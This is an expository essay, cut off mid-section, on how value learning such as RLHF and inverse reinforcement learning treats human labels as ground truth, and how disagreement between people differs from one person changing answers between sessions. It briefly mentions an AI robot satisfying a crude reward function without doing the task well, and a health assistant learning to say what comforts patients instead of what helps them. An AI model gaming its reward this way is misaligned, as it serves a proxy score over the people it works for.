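# Human mental states as ground truth for AI value learning: disagreement between people and between sessions

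## How value learning uses human judgements as ground truth

Value learning is the training of an AI system to infer what people value from their behaviour, their reports or signals from their bodies. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple attempt will often produce a robot that satisfies the function without scrambling the egg well. It is easier to let people judge the results. Each recorded judgement of one stimulus is a label, and researchers score the learner against the labels. Labels that researchers treat as correct answers in this way are called ground truth.

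Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have failed an exam and asks whether to sit it again. The developer has two candidate replies, a blunt one that states how far the mark fell short and sets out a study plan, and a consoling one that offers sympathy first and suggests waiting a term. Ruth and Omar each pick the more helpful reply in two labelling sessions, one on Monday and one on Thursday. Ruth picks the blunt reply on Monday and the consoling one on Thursday, while Omar picks the blunt reply both times. The developer now has three labels for the blunt reply and one for the consoling reply, and has to decide what the system should learn from them. It could learn the majority's answer, Omar's answer because he was consistent, Ruth's latest answer, or some record of the split. Possibly it should learn none of these, since neither Ruth nor Omar is the person who failed the exam.

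### Two routes to a reward function

Most value learning uses a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, with higher numbers for those that are more valued. The system then trains to score highly. The numbers can come from what people say about outputs or from what they do.

Preference learning takes human judgements from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip they preferred. Contractors could also call the two equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or incomparable, in which case the pair was left out of the data. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers fitted a neural network to these answers to estimate the reward function, while the agent trained on the current estimate. Between fifteen minutes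 and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the original tasks.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, applies the same procedure to text instead of video clips. People compare two replies to a prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which reply people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

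The usual link between answers and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) traces it to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered independently in 1952. In its modern form it reads:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

$P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a person picks reply A over reply B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies, and $e$ is the constant, about 2.718. If the blunt reply scores 2 and the consoling one scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so people should pick the blunt reply roughly 73 times in 100. They should pick it 50 times in 100 if the gap is 0, and about 95 times if the gap is 3.

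To fit the scores, the developer works backwards from the choices, searching for the scores that would have made those choices most probable. If 73 of 100 picks favour the blunt option, the gap between the two scores comes out at about 1. Only the gap is meaningful, because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit the choices of Ruth and Omar's colleagues just as well as 2 and 1.

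Christiano and colleagues adjusted for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, however much better one clip is than the other. Under that assumption, even a far worse clip wins one comparison in twenty.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward function from their behaviour instead of from their answers to questions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, which means finding rewards under which that behaviour would have been the best available. People often don't behave optimally, so *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers a probabilistic version for noisy, imperfect data such as driving. This version still needs some assumption about the planner, which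 is the process, including any biases, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) notes that inferring the reward requires some knowledge of the planner. The common choice is to assume that people are rational, which *Human irrationality* (2021) identifies as the central assumption of IRL methods.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both comparisons and demonstrations as approximately rational choices from a set of options. For a comparison, the set is the two items shown. For a demonstration, it is every course of action the person could have taken, even though nobody listed them. In both cases, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its reward times β, a number that represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At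 β = 0 the choice is random, and at high β the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, the model is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula.

Jeon and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person prefers the path around the rug to the path over it, the learner can rule out every reward function on which walking on the rug is good. It learns nothing about the destination, because both paths end there. A full demonstration rules out more, including reward functions on which arriving is bad, because the person could have gone elsewhere. But this extra information depends on a guess about what the alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the guess may be wrong. For example, if a person walks past a side door without noticing it, the learner could wrongly infer that they preferred not to use it.

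### The measurement model underneath

RLHF and IRL both treat a label roughly as a measurement, made up of a value plus an error, and assume that the errors cancel out given enough labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as implicitly assuming that each person has a preference about the reply, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal where people disagree. IRL similarly assumes that the person has a reward function, that behaviour expresses it, and that any departure from the best action is noise.

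Economists and psychologists used this idea long before AI researchers did. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a person's utility as latent, meaning not directly observed, and covers random utility models, in which a noisy version of that utility determines the choice. Different assumptions about the noise give different models, and Gumbel-distributed noise gives the Bradley-Terry model. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford course notes, lists utility and rationality among the key assumptions. It also mentions an early success, in which the economist McFadden used choice models to predict demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit before it was built.

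Forecasting how many people will board a train is less demanding than learning what they value. A transit authority can check its forecast by counting passengers once the trains run, and the forecast does not depend on whether boarding reveals anything about what they value. A developer who wants to check a value learner mostly has only more labels to check it against.

A famous example also supports the hope that errors cancel. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* retells Francis Galton's 1907 observation that hundreds of guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds when the ox weighed 1,198. It compares this with GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions. Five people read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and returned five different sets of tags. The published label kept any tag that at least two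 people had chosen, which left "approval", though three of the five had not picked it. Galton could check the average guess against the ox's measured weight. The commenter presumably felt something while typing, but there is no similar measurement of that feeling, and averaging over more readers does not provide one.

Ghafouri and colleagues still regard the measurement model as a reasonable approximation when people share an understanding of what they are judging, hold views that persist across time and setting, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. They think many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially where one reply is clearly better. Choosing between a garbled answer and a lucid one is probably a lot like the ox example, but the exam question is not.

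The effect of averaging also depends on why the labels vary. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't recorded in the data, such as who answered or what mood they were in. In the earlier example, the 73 blunt picks in 100 could come from a hundred people who all lean towards bluntness but waver, or from 73 who would always pick the blunt reply and 27 who never would. A Bradley-Terry fit returns a gap of 1 in both cases. More answers make that estimate more precise, but it describes individual preferences only if everyone wavers, because nobody in the split group has a lean of that size.

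*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, argues that the scores were never meant so literally. It says that using the Bradley-Terry model does not mean claiming that human values are scalar or logistic, and it calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". This seems right as a defence of using the formula to predict choices, but it is harder to defend training a system to maximise the score this way, because the proxy then becomes the goal. Lambert adds that the mathematics of reinforcement learning comes from control problems, where the same action in the same state earns a fixed return, but describes human preferences as constantly drifting with experience.

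### Three claims that share one name

When researchers call a set of labels ground truth, they may be making any of these claims:

1. The label records what the person answered. (Omar chose the blunt reply on Monday.)
2. The label reveals a mental state. (Omar values candour above comfort.)
3. The mental state is what the system ought to serve. (The chatbot should be blunt with people who fail exams.)

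A log file is enough to establish what Omar answered. High accuracy on held-out labels is also evidence only about answers. It shows that a reward model has captured how these people answer this sort of question, and it would show the same thing if they were all answering out of habit.

A researcher needs evidence from beyond the single task to infer Omar's state of mind from his answer. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the answer should stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, predict what the person actually chooses, and fit with related attitudes. Even then, a label can be an accurate and sincere answer to a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. Their example is the word "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If Omar takes "helpful" to mean "informative", he will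 pick the blunt reply every time, and his labels will not show whether he would want a friend in that position to hear it. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that consistency checks do not detect this problem. A researcher would have to interview annotators about how they read the question, or test statistically whether different groups read it differently.

Deciding what the chatbot should do based on Omar's state of mind is a different kind of step, and better measurement does not help with it. Even if Omar really does value candour above comfort, whether a chatbot should treat strangers accordingly depends on whose values count and whether this one deserves weight. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about a health assistant that learns to say what patients rate as comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. The patients may really feel comforted, and the labels may have captured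 that well. Lambert connects the problem to Hume's point that an "ought" does not follow from an "is". Getting from one to the other requires a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake or a value, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

Some people openly assume that serving a person consists in satisfying that person's preferences, so that knowing the preference settles what to do. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this family of views preferentist. They separate its descriptive part (people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and a reward function can represent those preferences) from its normative part (an aligned system should satisfy them). They reject both, and observe that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Whether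 or not they are right to reject both parts, the normative part is a philosophical premise that a preferentist has to defend by argument, because more data cannot establish it.

Much of the technical literature leaves open whose values a system should learn or what counts as a value, sometimes with good reason. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that systems can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and explicitly sets aside whose preferences to serve and how to combine them. That is reasonable as long as other work addresses those questions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) annotates 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The sample grew out of four highly cited papers on training with human feedback or preferences,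 so it probably leans towards the research most likely to do this. Even so, when a paper leaves "values" undefined, readers cannot tell whether its labels are meant to support a claim about answers, about minds or about what a machine should do.

### What consistency might add

Within-person consistency is the degree to which one person gives the same label to the same stimulus on different occasions. A common measure is test-retest agreement, the share of repeated items on which two answers by the same person match. Omar's two answers match and Ruth's do not. (Larger swings occur: Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored one and the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.)

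Consistency is appealing because a developer can check it with a single person, without a second opinion or an independent measurement of the right answer. If Omar makes the same choice again on Thursday, his label is less likely to have come from a slip of the finger or a passing mood. That may tempt the developer to treat the label as the learning target, the quantity the trained system should match or promote.

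Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers give limited evidence of what a person values. A person whose scores never change, with a gap of 1 in favour of the blunt reply, picks that reply with probability 0.73 each time. If the two answers are independent, they match with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 0.61, so this person would reverse themselves on about four repeats in ten even though their values stayed the same. Ruth's switch therefore doesn't prove that she lacks a settled value. Omar's two blunt picks don't show that his preference is strong either, since the person in this example would make the same two picks slightly more than half the time.

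More repeats would distinguish Omar from the waverer. It is still an open question whether one person's consistency, however well established, justifies moving from "this is what Omar answered" to "this is what the system ought to serve". To justify that step, his consistency would have to be evidence that his answer comes from something he values and not from a fixed reading of the word "helpful". It would also have to give a reason for a chatbot to act on that value when it talks to somebody else.

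## Separating disagreement between people from change within a person

If a hundred people each compare the two exam replies once and split 50/50, they may disagree with each other, or each of them may be undecided. As with the 73 blunt picks in 100, a larger sample would not show which. The developer might offer two styles of reply to a divided population but drop the question for an undecided one. To tell the cases apart, someone has to ask the same people again.

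### What a second answer adds

Let $p$ be the probability that a given person picks the blunt reply on any one occasion. It varies from person to person, and its mean over the population is $m$. If one person answers twice, the answers differ when they pick blunt then consoling, or consoling then blunt. Each order has probability $p(1-p)$, so the average rate at which people contradict themselves is $E[2p(1-p)]$, where $E$ stands for the average over people. Two people drawn at random each pick the blunt reply with probability $m$, as far as anyone can tell in advance, so they contradict each other at a rate of $2m(1-m)$. Since the average of $p^2$ equals $m^2$ plus the variance of $p$, subtracting the first rate from the second gives:

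$$2m(1-m) - E[2p(1-p)] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

So different people disagree with each other at least as often as people disagree with themselves between sessions. The difference between the two rates is twice the variance of $p$, which is zero only if everyone has the same $p$.

In a divided population, for example, half the people might have $p = 0.85$ and half $p = 0.15$, while in an undecided population everyone has $p = 0.5$. In both, pooled labels split 50/50 and two strangers disagree half the time. But people reverse themselves with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255 in the divided population and 0.5 in the undecided one. The gap between the rate at which strangers disagree and the rate at which people reverse themselves is therefore 0.245 in the divided population and zero in the undecided one. Fifty people answering twice would usually be enough to tell the two populations apart,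 but even ten thousand people answering once would not be, because single answers split 50/50 in both.

Two answers per person give the variance of $p$ but not the shape of its distribution. In a third population, 24.5% of people always pick the blunt reply, 24.5% never do, and the remaining 51% choose at random with equal odds. The pooled split is again 50/50 and the self-disagreement rate is again 0.255. Even three answers each don't distinguish this population from the divided one. With four answers each, about 10% of people in the divided population split two against two, compared with about 19% in the third.

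All of this assumes that a person's answers are independent once $p$ is fixed, as if they decided afresh each time. Memory breaks this assumption. Suppose half the people in the undecided population remember on Thursday what they picked on Monday, and repeat it to avoid looking fickle. The other half still reverse themselves half the time, so the self-disagreement rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25. That is almost the same as the rate for the divided population, so the developer would conclude that these undecided people hold firm, opposed views. A mood that lasts through a sitting has a similar effect on questions repeated during that sitting.

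*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) builds the assumption into its definition of a person's primary label, which is the label they would give most often if they labelled the same item attentively and repeatedly, with no memory of earlier labels. The paper pictures the person doing the task in several parallel worlds at once. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers have to wait between sessions instead. A long wait gives people time to forget, but also time to change their minds, in which case $p$ itself has moved. If Ruth was sure of the blunt reply on Monday and equally sure of the consoling one on Thursday, the formula classifies her as wavering.

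### A limit on prediction

The same arithmetic limits how well any system could predict these labels. For one person and one item, let $q$ be the probability of the answer that the person gives more often. A predictor that gives one fixed answer for that item can't be right more than a fraction $q$ of the time. Two of the person's answers match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one, so test-retest agreement $a$ equals $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Solving for $q$ gives:

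$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

At an agreement of 0.745, the figure for the divided population, the limit is 0.85. At an agreement of 0.9 it is about 0.95.

The formula still gives an upper bound when $a$ is an average over many people and items. It is concave in $a$, so the average of the individual limits can't exceed the limit at the average $a$, though it can be much lower. For example, if half the items are settled ($a = 1$) and half are coin tosses ($a = 0.5$), average agreement is 0.75 and the formula gives a limit of 85% accuracy, but the best fixed answers would be right only 75% of the time. Memory loosens the bound further, because it raises agreement without making a first answer easier to predict.

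The limit is higher than the agreement rate because either of a person's two answers could be the stray one when they disagree, whereas a predictor that has found the person's usual answer adds no stray answers of its own. This is one reason to be wary of the common claim that agreement between annotators sets a ceiling on a model's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to dispute that claim in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. The limit also applies only to a fixed prediction. If Ruth picks the consoling reply whenever she has slept badly, a predictor that knew how she had slept could beat the limit, because it would have some of the hidden context.

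In the divided population, a predictor that can learn each person's habits reaches 85% accuracy, while one that must give everyone the same answer reaches 50%. In the undecided population, both reach only 50%, so personalising the system would not help.

Gordon and colleagues use this distinction to re-score classifiers that detect things like toxic comments. They start from the self-disagreement rate $r$, which is $1 - a$, and solve for the probability that a label departs from the person's primary label:

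$$p_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}$$

The accuracy limit above is $1 - p_{\text{flip}}$. The method then removes the estimated flips from the observed labels. With two possible labels, the corrected share is the observed share minus $p_{\text{flip}}$, divided by $1 - 2p_{\text{flip}}$. If 30% of annotators call a comment toxic and 15% of labels are flips, an estimated share of about 21% would call it toxic as their primary label.

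They applied this to a well-known comment toxicity task on which developers had reported ROC AUC scores of up to 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Even an ideal classifier that always returned the majority's label scored only 0.73 against the individual annotators' estimated primary labels. The correction had already removed the estimated flips, so the remaining error should mostly come from people who disagree with the majority and would do so again.

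The correction works only if each person leans toward one label. At $p = 0.5$ there is no primary label to recover, and the denominator is zero. The estimate of $p_{\text{flip}}$ is also rough, because few datasets contain enough repeated labels from the same person on the same item. Gordon and colleagues therefore combine repeats from items on which annotators disagree to a similar degree. Where a dataset contains no repeats, they predict each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators and count wrong predictions as flips. They acknowledge that this works badly for a person whose stable opinion no group shares. The method would make such a person appear inconsistent.

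### Shared taste, private taste and the occasion

Ratings on a scale allow a finer split than choices do. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat a label as the item's true value plus three deviations, which come from the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and the circumstances of the occasion. They illustrate the last two with two annotators who each check factual claims twice. One answers "true" both times when asked whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, while the other answers "false" both times. One of them also changes from "true" to "false" when asked again whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is.

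Fact-checking has right answers, so both deviations are errors. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues extend the model so that each annotator can have their own true label. This matters because a single number per annotator can describe someone who is harsh on everything, but not someone who reliably likes one item more than other people do and the next item less.

Psychologists studying facial attractiveness ran into this problem well before AI researchers did. Many had written that people largely agree about who is attractive, but Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that their data could not support the claim. In his first experiment, about thirty people rated photographs of 77 faces from 1 to 7. They saw all the faces once beforehand so they could decide how to use the scale. A week later they rated every face again, in a new random order.

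Two different judges' ratings correlated at about 0.40 on average, while a judge's own ratings correlated at 0.74 from one week to the next. As with the binary choices, the gap shows private taste. Hönekopp points out that if a judge's own ratings had also correlated at only 0.40, shared taste would explain everything stable in the ratings, and the agreement between judges, though it looks poor, would be the highest possible.

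He estimated each part from an analysis of variance:

| Component | What it represents | Share of variance | Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Shared taste: some faces rate higher with most judges | 34.0% | None, since the cases really differ |
| Judge × face | Private taste: a judge keeps rating a face above or below what others would expect | 32.7% | Pattern noise |
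| Judge | A judge rates all faces high or low | 12.6% | Level noise |
| Judge × session | A judge rates all faces higher or lower one week than the other | 2.4% | Occasion noise |
| Error | A judge's rating of one face changes between weeks | 18.2% | Occasion noise |

With only one session, private taste could not have been separated from error. Together they made up about 51% of the variance, and a researcher could have called all of it noise. The second session shows that nearly two thirds of that 51% was stable. Very little of the variance came from judges being more generous to everybody in one week than the other. Most of the change within judges was specific to particular faces.

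Private taste made up 49% of the stable variance if the "judge" row is left out and 57% if it counts as private taste. Hönekopp reports both figures because low ratings are ambiguous. A judge who gives three faces 1, 2 and 3 when the averages are 3, 4 and 5 may find them as attractive as other judges do but give lower numbers, or she may find all three less attractive. His third experiment, with 100 students and 54 faces, offers some evidence that such differences partly reflect how attractive judges find the faces. Judges who gave higher ratings also tended to look at the faces for longer. The four correlations were weak, between 0.23 and 0.31, and one fell just short of significance.

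These percentages depend heavily on the set of faces. When Hönekopp kept only the faces with middling average ratings, the private share averaged 84% across his three experiments. When he kept only the top and bottom quarters, it fell to 35%. The amount of private taste hardly moved (0.64 in one case and 0.68 in the other, in squared rating points), while shared taste rose from 0.13 to 1.26. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that half of taste is also private for chatbot replies. People will seem to share their values if a developer compares mostly lucid replies with garbled ones, but the same people will seem to share very little if the replies are about equally good on average. The private share also depends on what people are judging. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) used the same method in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* and found that personal taste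 was particularly strong for abstract art.

The last column of the table comes from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's work on professional judgement. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of their book, uses the example of two judges sentencing the same ten defendants. A difference in the judges' average severity is level noise, while variation in either judge's sentences between a tired or hurried day and a rested one is occasion noise. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives underwriters' differing prices for the same insurance policy as an example of pattern noise, and a radiologist's differing readings of the same mammogram on different days as one of occasion noise.

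These are statistically close to Hönekopp's components, but Hönekopp calls a stable difference between people "taste", while the other account calls it "noise". The labels differ because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is sitting, whereas nobody is entitled to be found equally attractive by everyone. The variance table can show that Omar's liking for blunt replies is stable, but deciding whether to respect it as a value or average it away as a bias takes a normative assumption.

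### What agreement statistics leave out

Most datasets come with a single number for agreement instead of a table like Hönekopp's. The simplest is the percentage of labels that match, but two annotators who both call nearly everything harmless will match most of the time even if neither is paying attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, gives the formula as:

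$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement between two annotators, and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments. They agree that 90 are harmless, and each flags five that the other does not. Observed agreement is 90%, but since both use "harmless" 95% of the time, chance alone would produce 90.5%, and kappa is slightly below zero. If they had used the two labels equally often, the same 90% would have given a kappa of 0.8. James calls this sensitivity to lopsided labels the kappa paradox, and lists Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, as a more stable alternative. Reporting the raw percentage alongside kappa is sensible because it helps readers tell whether a low kappa reflects frequent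 disagreement or lopsided labels.

A more serious problem for value learning is that kappa between annotators can be the same whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided. Imagine a dataset in which every item splits people 50/50, with different people on each side each time. Two random annotators agree half the time, as expected by chance, so kappa is 0 whether the population is divided or undecided. If a researcher computes kappa between one person's two sessions, it is 0.49 for the divided population and still 0 for the undecided one. Kappa can therefore separate the two cases if the researcher compares labels from the same person.

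Krippendorff's alpha equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It handles any number of annotators, missing labels, and rating scales, where the researcher can count nearby ratings as a small disagreement. This makes it popular for large annotation projects where nobody labels everything. But the result depends on how the researcher defines the distance between ratings. Alpha also combines all disagreement into one total, so Jessica's low ratings, a firm difference of taste and a slip of the finger all lower it.

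The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. It has several versions, and the choice between them can change the conclusion. With Hönekopp's components, the ICC is 0.34, the "face" share of the total, if the question is whether two judges would give a face the same number. It rises to 0.40 if Jessica's habit of rating everyone lower doesn't count as disagreement. For the reliability of the average of thirty judges, it rises to 0.95, because averaging reduces the effects of both private taste and error.

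That last figure matches the Cronbach's alpha that Hönekopp obtained. High alphas like this one had led other researchers to write that standards of beauty are shared. But Hönekopp calculates that eighty judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 with each other would still produce an alpha of 0.90. Such an alpha means that another eighty judges would give nearly the same averages, even if hardly anyone agreed with those averages. Someone who reports that a reward model's training labels are "reliable" may mean that the average is reproducible, which does not show whether individual people hold the view it represents.

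None of these statistics can show that annotators are measuring the right thing. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines may too, by pushing people towards superficial judgements. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a story about UCLA researchers who categorised television programmes by violence. The researchers worked so hard on annotator agreement that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

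### What a dataset has to contain

To separate disagreement between people from change within a person, a researcher needs the same people to label the same items in more than one session. If the items are faces rated for attractiveness, for example, several people have to rate each face so that the researcher can tell whether a high rating reflects an attractive face or a generous judge. Each person also has to rate many faces, to show whether they are generous in general or like one face in particular. The second session is needed to separate a person's stable taste from whatever affected their ratings that day. Separating slips from moods also requires repeats within a session, because a mood may last the whole session and a slip does not.

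The dataset also has to keep the individual labels, with a code for each person and the time of each answer. If a developer publishes only the majority label, nobody can reconstruct the split.

Not every item needs to be repeated. Gordon and colleagues note that many crowdsourced datasets already contain some repeated questions, which developers included as attention checks. These are useful, but annotators may remember their first answers if the repeats come minutes apart. And if the developer removes people who fail the check, this removes people with no settled opinion as well as careless ones, so everyone left appears to have a settled opinion.

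Without repeated judgments from the same people, researchers can fall back on the type of task. Kraus and Kroll distinguish three types. Tasks such as counting words have observable answers. In tasks such as classifying images, guidelines can define the answer, but some ambiguity remains. Tasks such as identifying sexist language draw on people's own beliefs. They advise treating disagreement as noise when people count words and preserving it when people judge sexism, though they accept that subjective tasks contain some noise too. This is a reasonable starting point, but researchers can't tell from the type of task how much of the disagreement is noise. For example, choosing between a blunt reply and a consoling one draws on personal beliefs, but most people asked about it might still have no stable preference.

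## How often people change their answers between sessions

People who answer a question on two different days change their answer roughly one time in five if the question divides people, but almost never if one option is plainly better. These figures come mostly from choices between fictional kidney patients and from social surveys. In a much smaller retest with chatbot replies, people changed their answer nearly one time in three.

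### Stability and agreement on one scale

Researchers report consistency using two measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer asks Ruth about the exam replies in ten sessions, and she picks the blunt one eight times and the consoling one twice. Her response stability, the share of her answers that match her most frequent answer, is 80%. Her test-retest agreement is the share of pairs of answers that match. Ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 28 are both blunt and one is both consoling, so 29 pairs match, or 64%. The same ten answers can therefore be reported as 20% instability or as a 36% chance that two of her answers differ.

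Stability also depends on how often the researcher asks. Someone who tosses a coin every time will still favour one side by luck, and their average stability comes out at about 62% over ten answers, 66% over six and 75% over two. Their test-retest agreement is 50% in every case, which makes agreement the better unit for comparing studies. If a study gives the average stability $\bar{s}$, its standard deviation across people $\sigma$, and the number of answers per person $n$, the average agreement is:

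$$a = 1 - \frac{2n}{n-1}\left[\bar{s}(1-\bar{s}) - \sigma^2\right]$$

The spread of stability across people matters because ten people who are each 80% stable contradict themselves more often than five who are 100% stable and five who are 60% stable, although both groups average 80%.

### Choosing between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared once in every session of Study One and twice in every session of Study Two. The researchers varied which patient appeared on the left and the order of the features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed data from 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

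Three of the repeated pairs in Study Two had an obvious answer. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B only 5, and A also had more dependents and had waited longer. Participants chose A 99.2% of the time. The other three pairs were controversial. In one, A would gain 25 years and B 20, and A had more elderly dependents, but B had waited longer and would be able to work more hours after the transplant. Participants chose A 63.2% of the time.

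Average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the uncontroversial pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the controversial ones. By the formula above, two answers from the same person matched about 98–99% of the time on the uncontroversial pairs and about 78–82% of the time on the controversial ones. (The paper's abstract puts instability on controversial scenarios at around 10–18%, but its results tables give 10–14%.)

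These figures show that the even splits on the three controversial pairs mostly reflect people who lean in opposite directions, although individuals also wavered a good deal. On the most evenly split pair, patient A won 52.9% of the choices, so two people chosen at random would disagree about 50% of the time, while one person's two answers disagreed only about 20% of the time. By the arithmetic of the previous section, somewhat over half of the disagreement on this pair came from lasting differences between people, and the same is true of the other two pairs.

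Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs, but perfect stability is a demanding standard. A participant who completed Study Two answered the controversial pairs sixty times in total, and someone who gave their usual answer 96% of the time would have only about a one in twelve chance of giving it all sixty times.

People varied widely around the average. On any one controversial pair, between 15 and 23 participants gave the same answer every time, while three or four were close to an even split. (These counts are slightly off, since the paper's table adds up to 55 people.) A developer who knew only the average would probably overestimate how often the consistent participants changed their answers and underestimate it for those near an even split.

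Study One used different features, including past crimes and alcohol consumption. Boerstler and colleagues meant three of its repeated pairs to be controversial, but only one really divided people, 59% to 41%. Stability on that pair was 89.7%, or about 85% agreement. The other two were fairly one-sided, with about 92% choosing the same patient, and their stability was 95.3% and 93.9%. Answers therefore seem to become gradually less stable as a question becomes more contested.

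### Models fitted to a single session

The repeated pairs were only a small part of the data. To use the rest, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. They used each model to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients (5.76 million pairs in Study Two) and counted how often two models predicted the same choice. They used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and logistic regression, which gave similar results.

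In Study Two, random forests fitted to the same person's answers in two sessions agreed on 79.6% of cases on average, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. Boerstler and colleagues call the small difference surprising, because one would expect people to agree with themselves much more than with others.

As a control, they also invented a rule that gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, breaks ties by the number of elderly dependents, then by years of life gained, and so on. They applied it to the pairs that the participants had seen and fitted models to each session's answers separately. The models' predictions matched in only 88.6% of cases, even though the rule was the same in every session.

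The missing 11.4 points are fitting error. Sixty answers are not enough to determine a rule over millions of possible pairs, so each model predicts slightly different answers for the other pairs. If the models' errors are independent, each model is wrong about 6% of the time. More than half of the 20.4 points of disagreement between one person's sessions could therefore have arisen even if that person had followed a fixed rule. The highest agreement between one participant's session models was 89.6%, slightly above the average for the fixed rule.

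Randomness in close calls could also contribute to the gap between 79.6% and 88.6%, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that participants changed their decision-making model between sessions. The invented rule always gives the same answer to the same question, but someone with constant priorities might still vary on close calls, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The models fitted to that person's sessions would then differ more than those fitted to the rule. A fairer control would be simulated people with fixed weights and a realistic amount of randomness in their choices. Boerstler and colleagues raise a related possibility in their discussion, that some people are indifferent between similar patients and choose differently each time while following a consistent strategy.

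The 79.6% and 73.4% figures are also not directly comparable, because the figure for the same person comes from models trained on one session each, while the figure for different people comes from models trained on all of each person's sessions. With up to ten times as much data, the models of different people contain less fitting error, and any day-to-day changes partly average out. Both effects raise agreement between people relative to agreement within a person.

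A rough correction assumes that each session's model departs from the person's overall model independently, and no more often on close calls than on easy ones. Under those assumptions, single-session models of two different people would agree on about 64% of cases, which would make the gap 16 points instead of 6. The real agreement rate is probably between 64% and 73%, because departures do cluster on close calls, where people also disagree with each other. The repeated pairs, which need no fitted model, also suggest a gap larger than 6 points. On the controversial pairs, people matched their own answers about 80% of the time and strangers' answers 50–60% of the time.

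### A larger repeat of the kidney study

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with many more people. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who finished all five took just over eight days. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in each session. In the easiest, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each patient.

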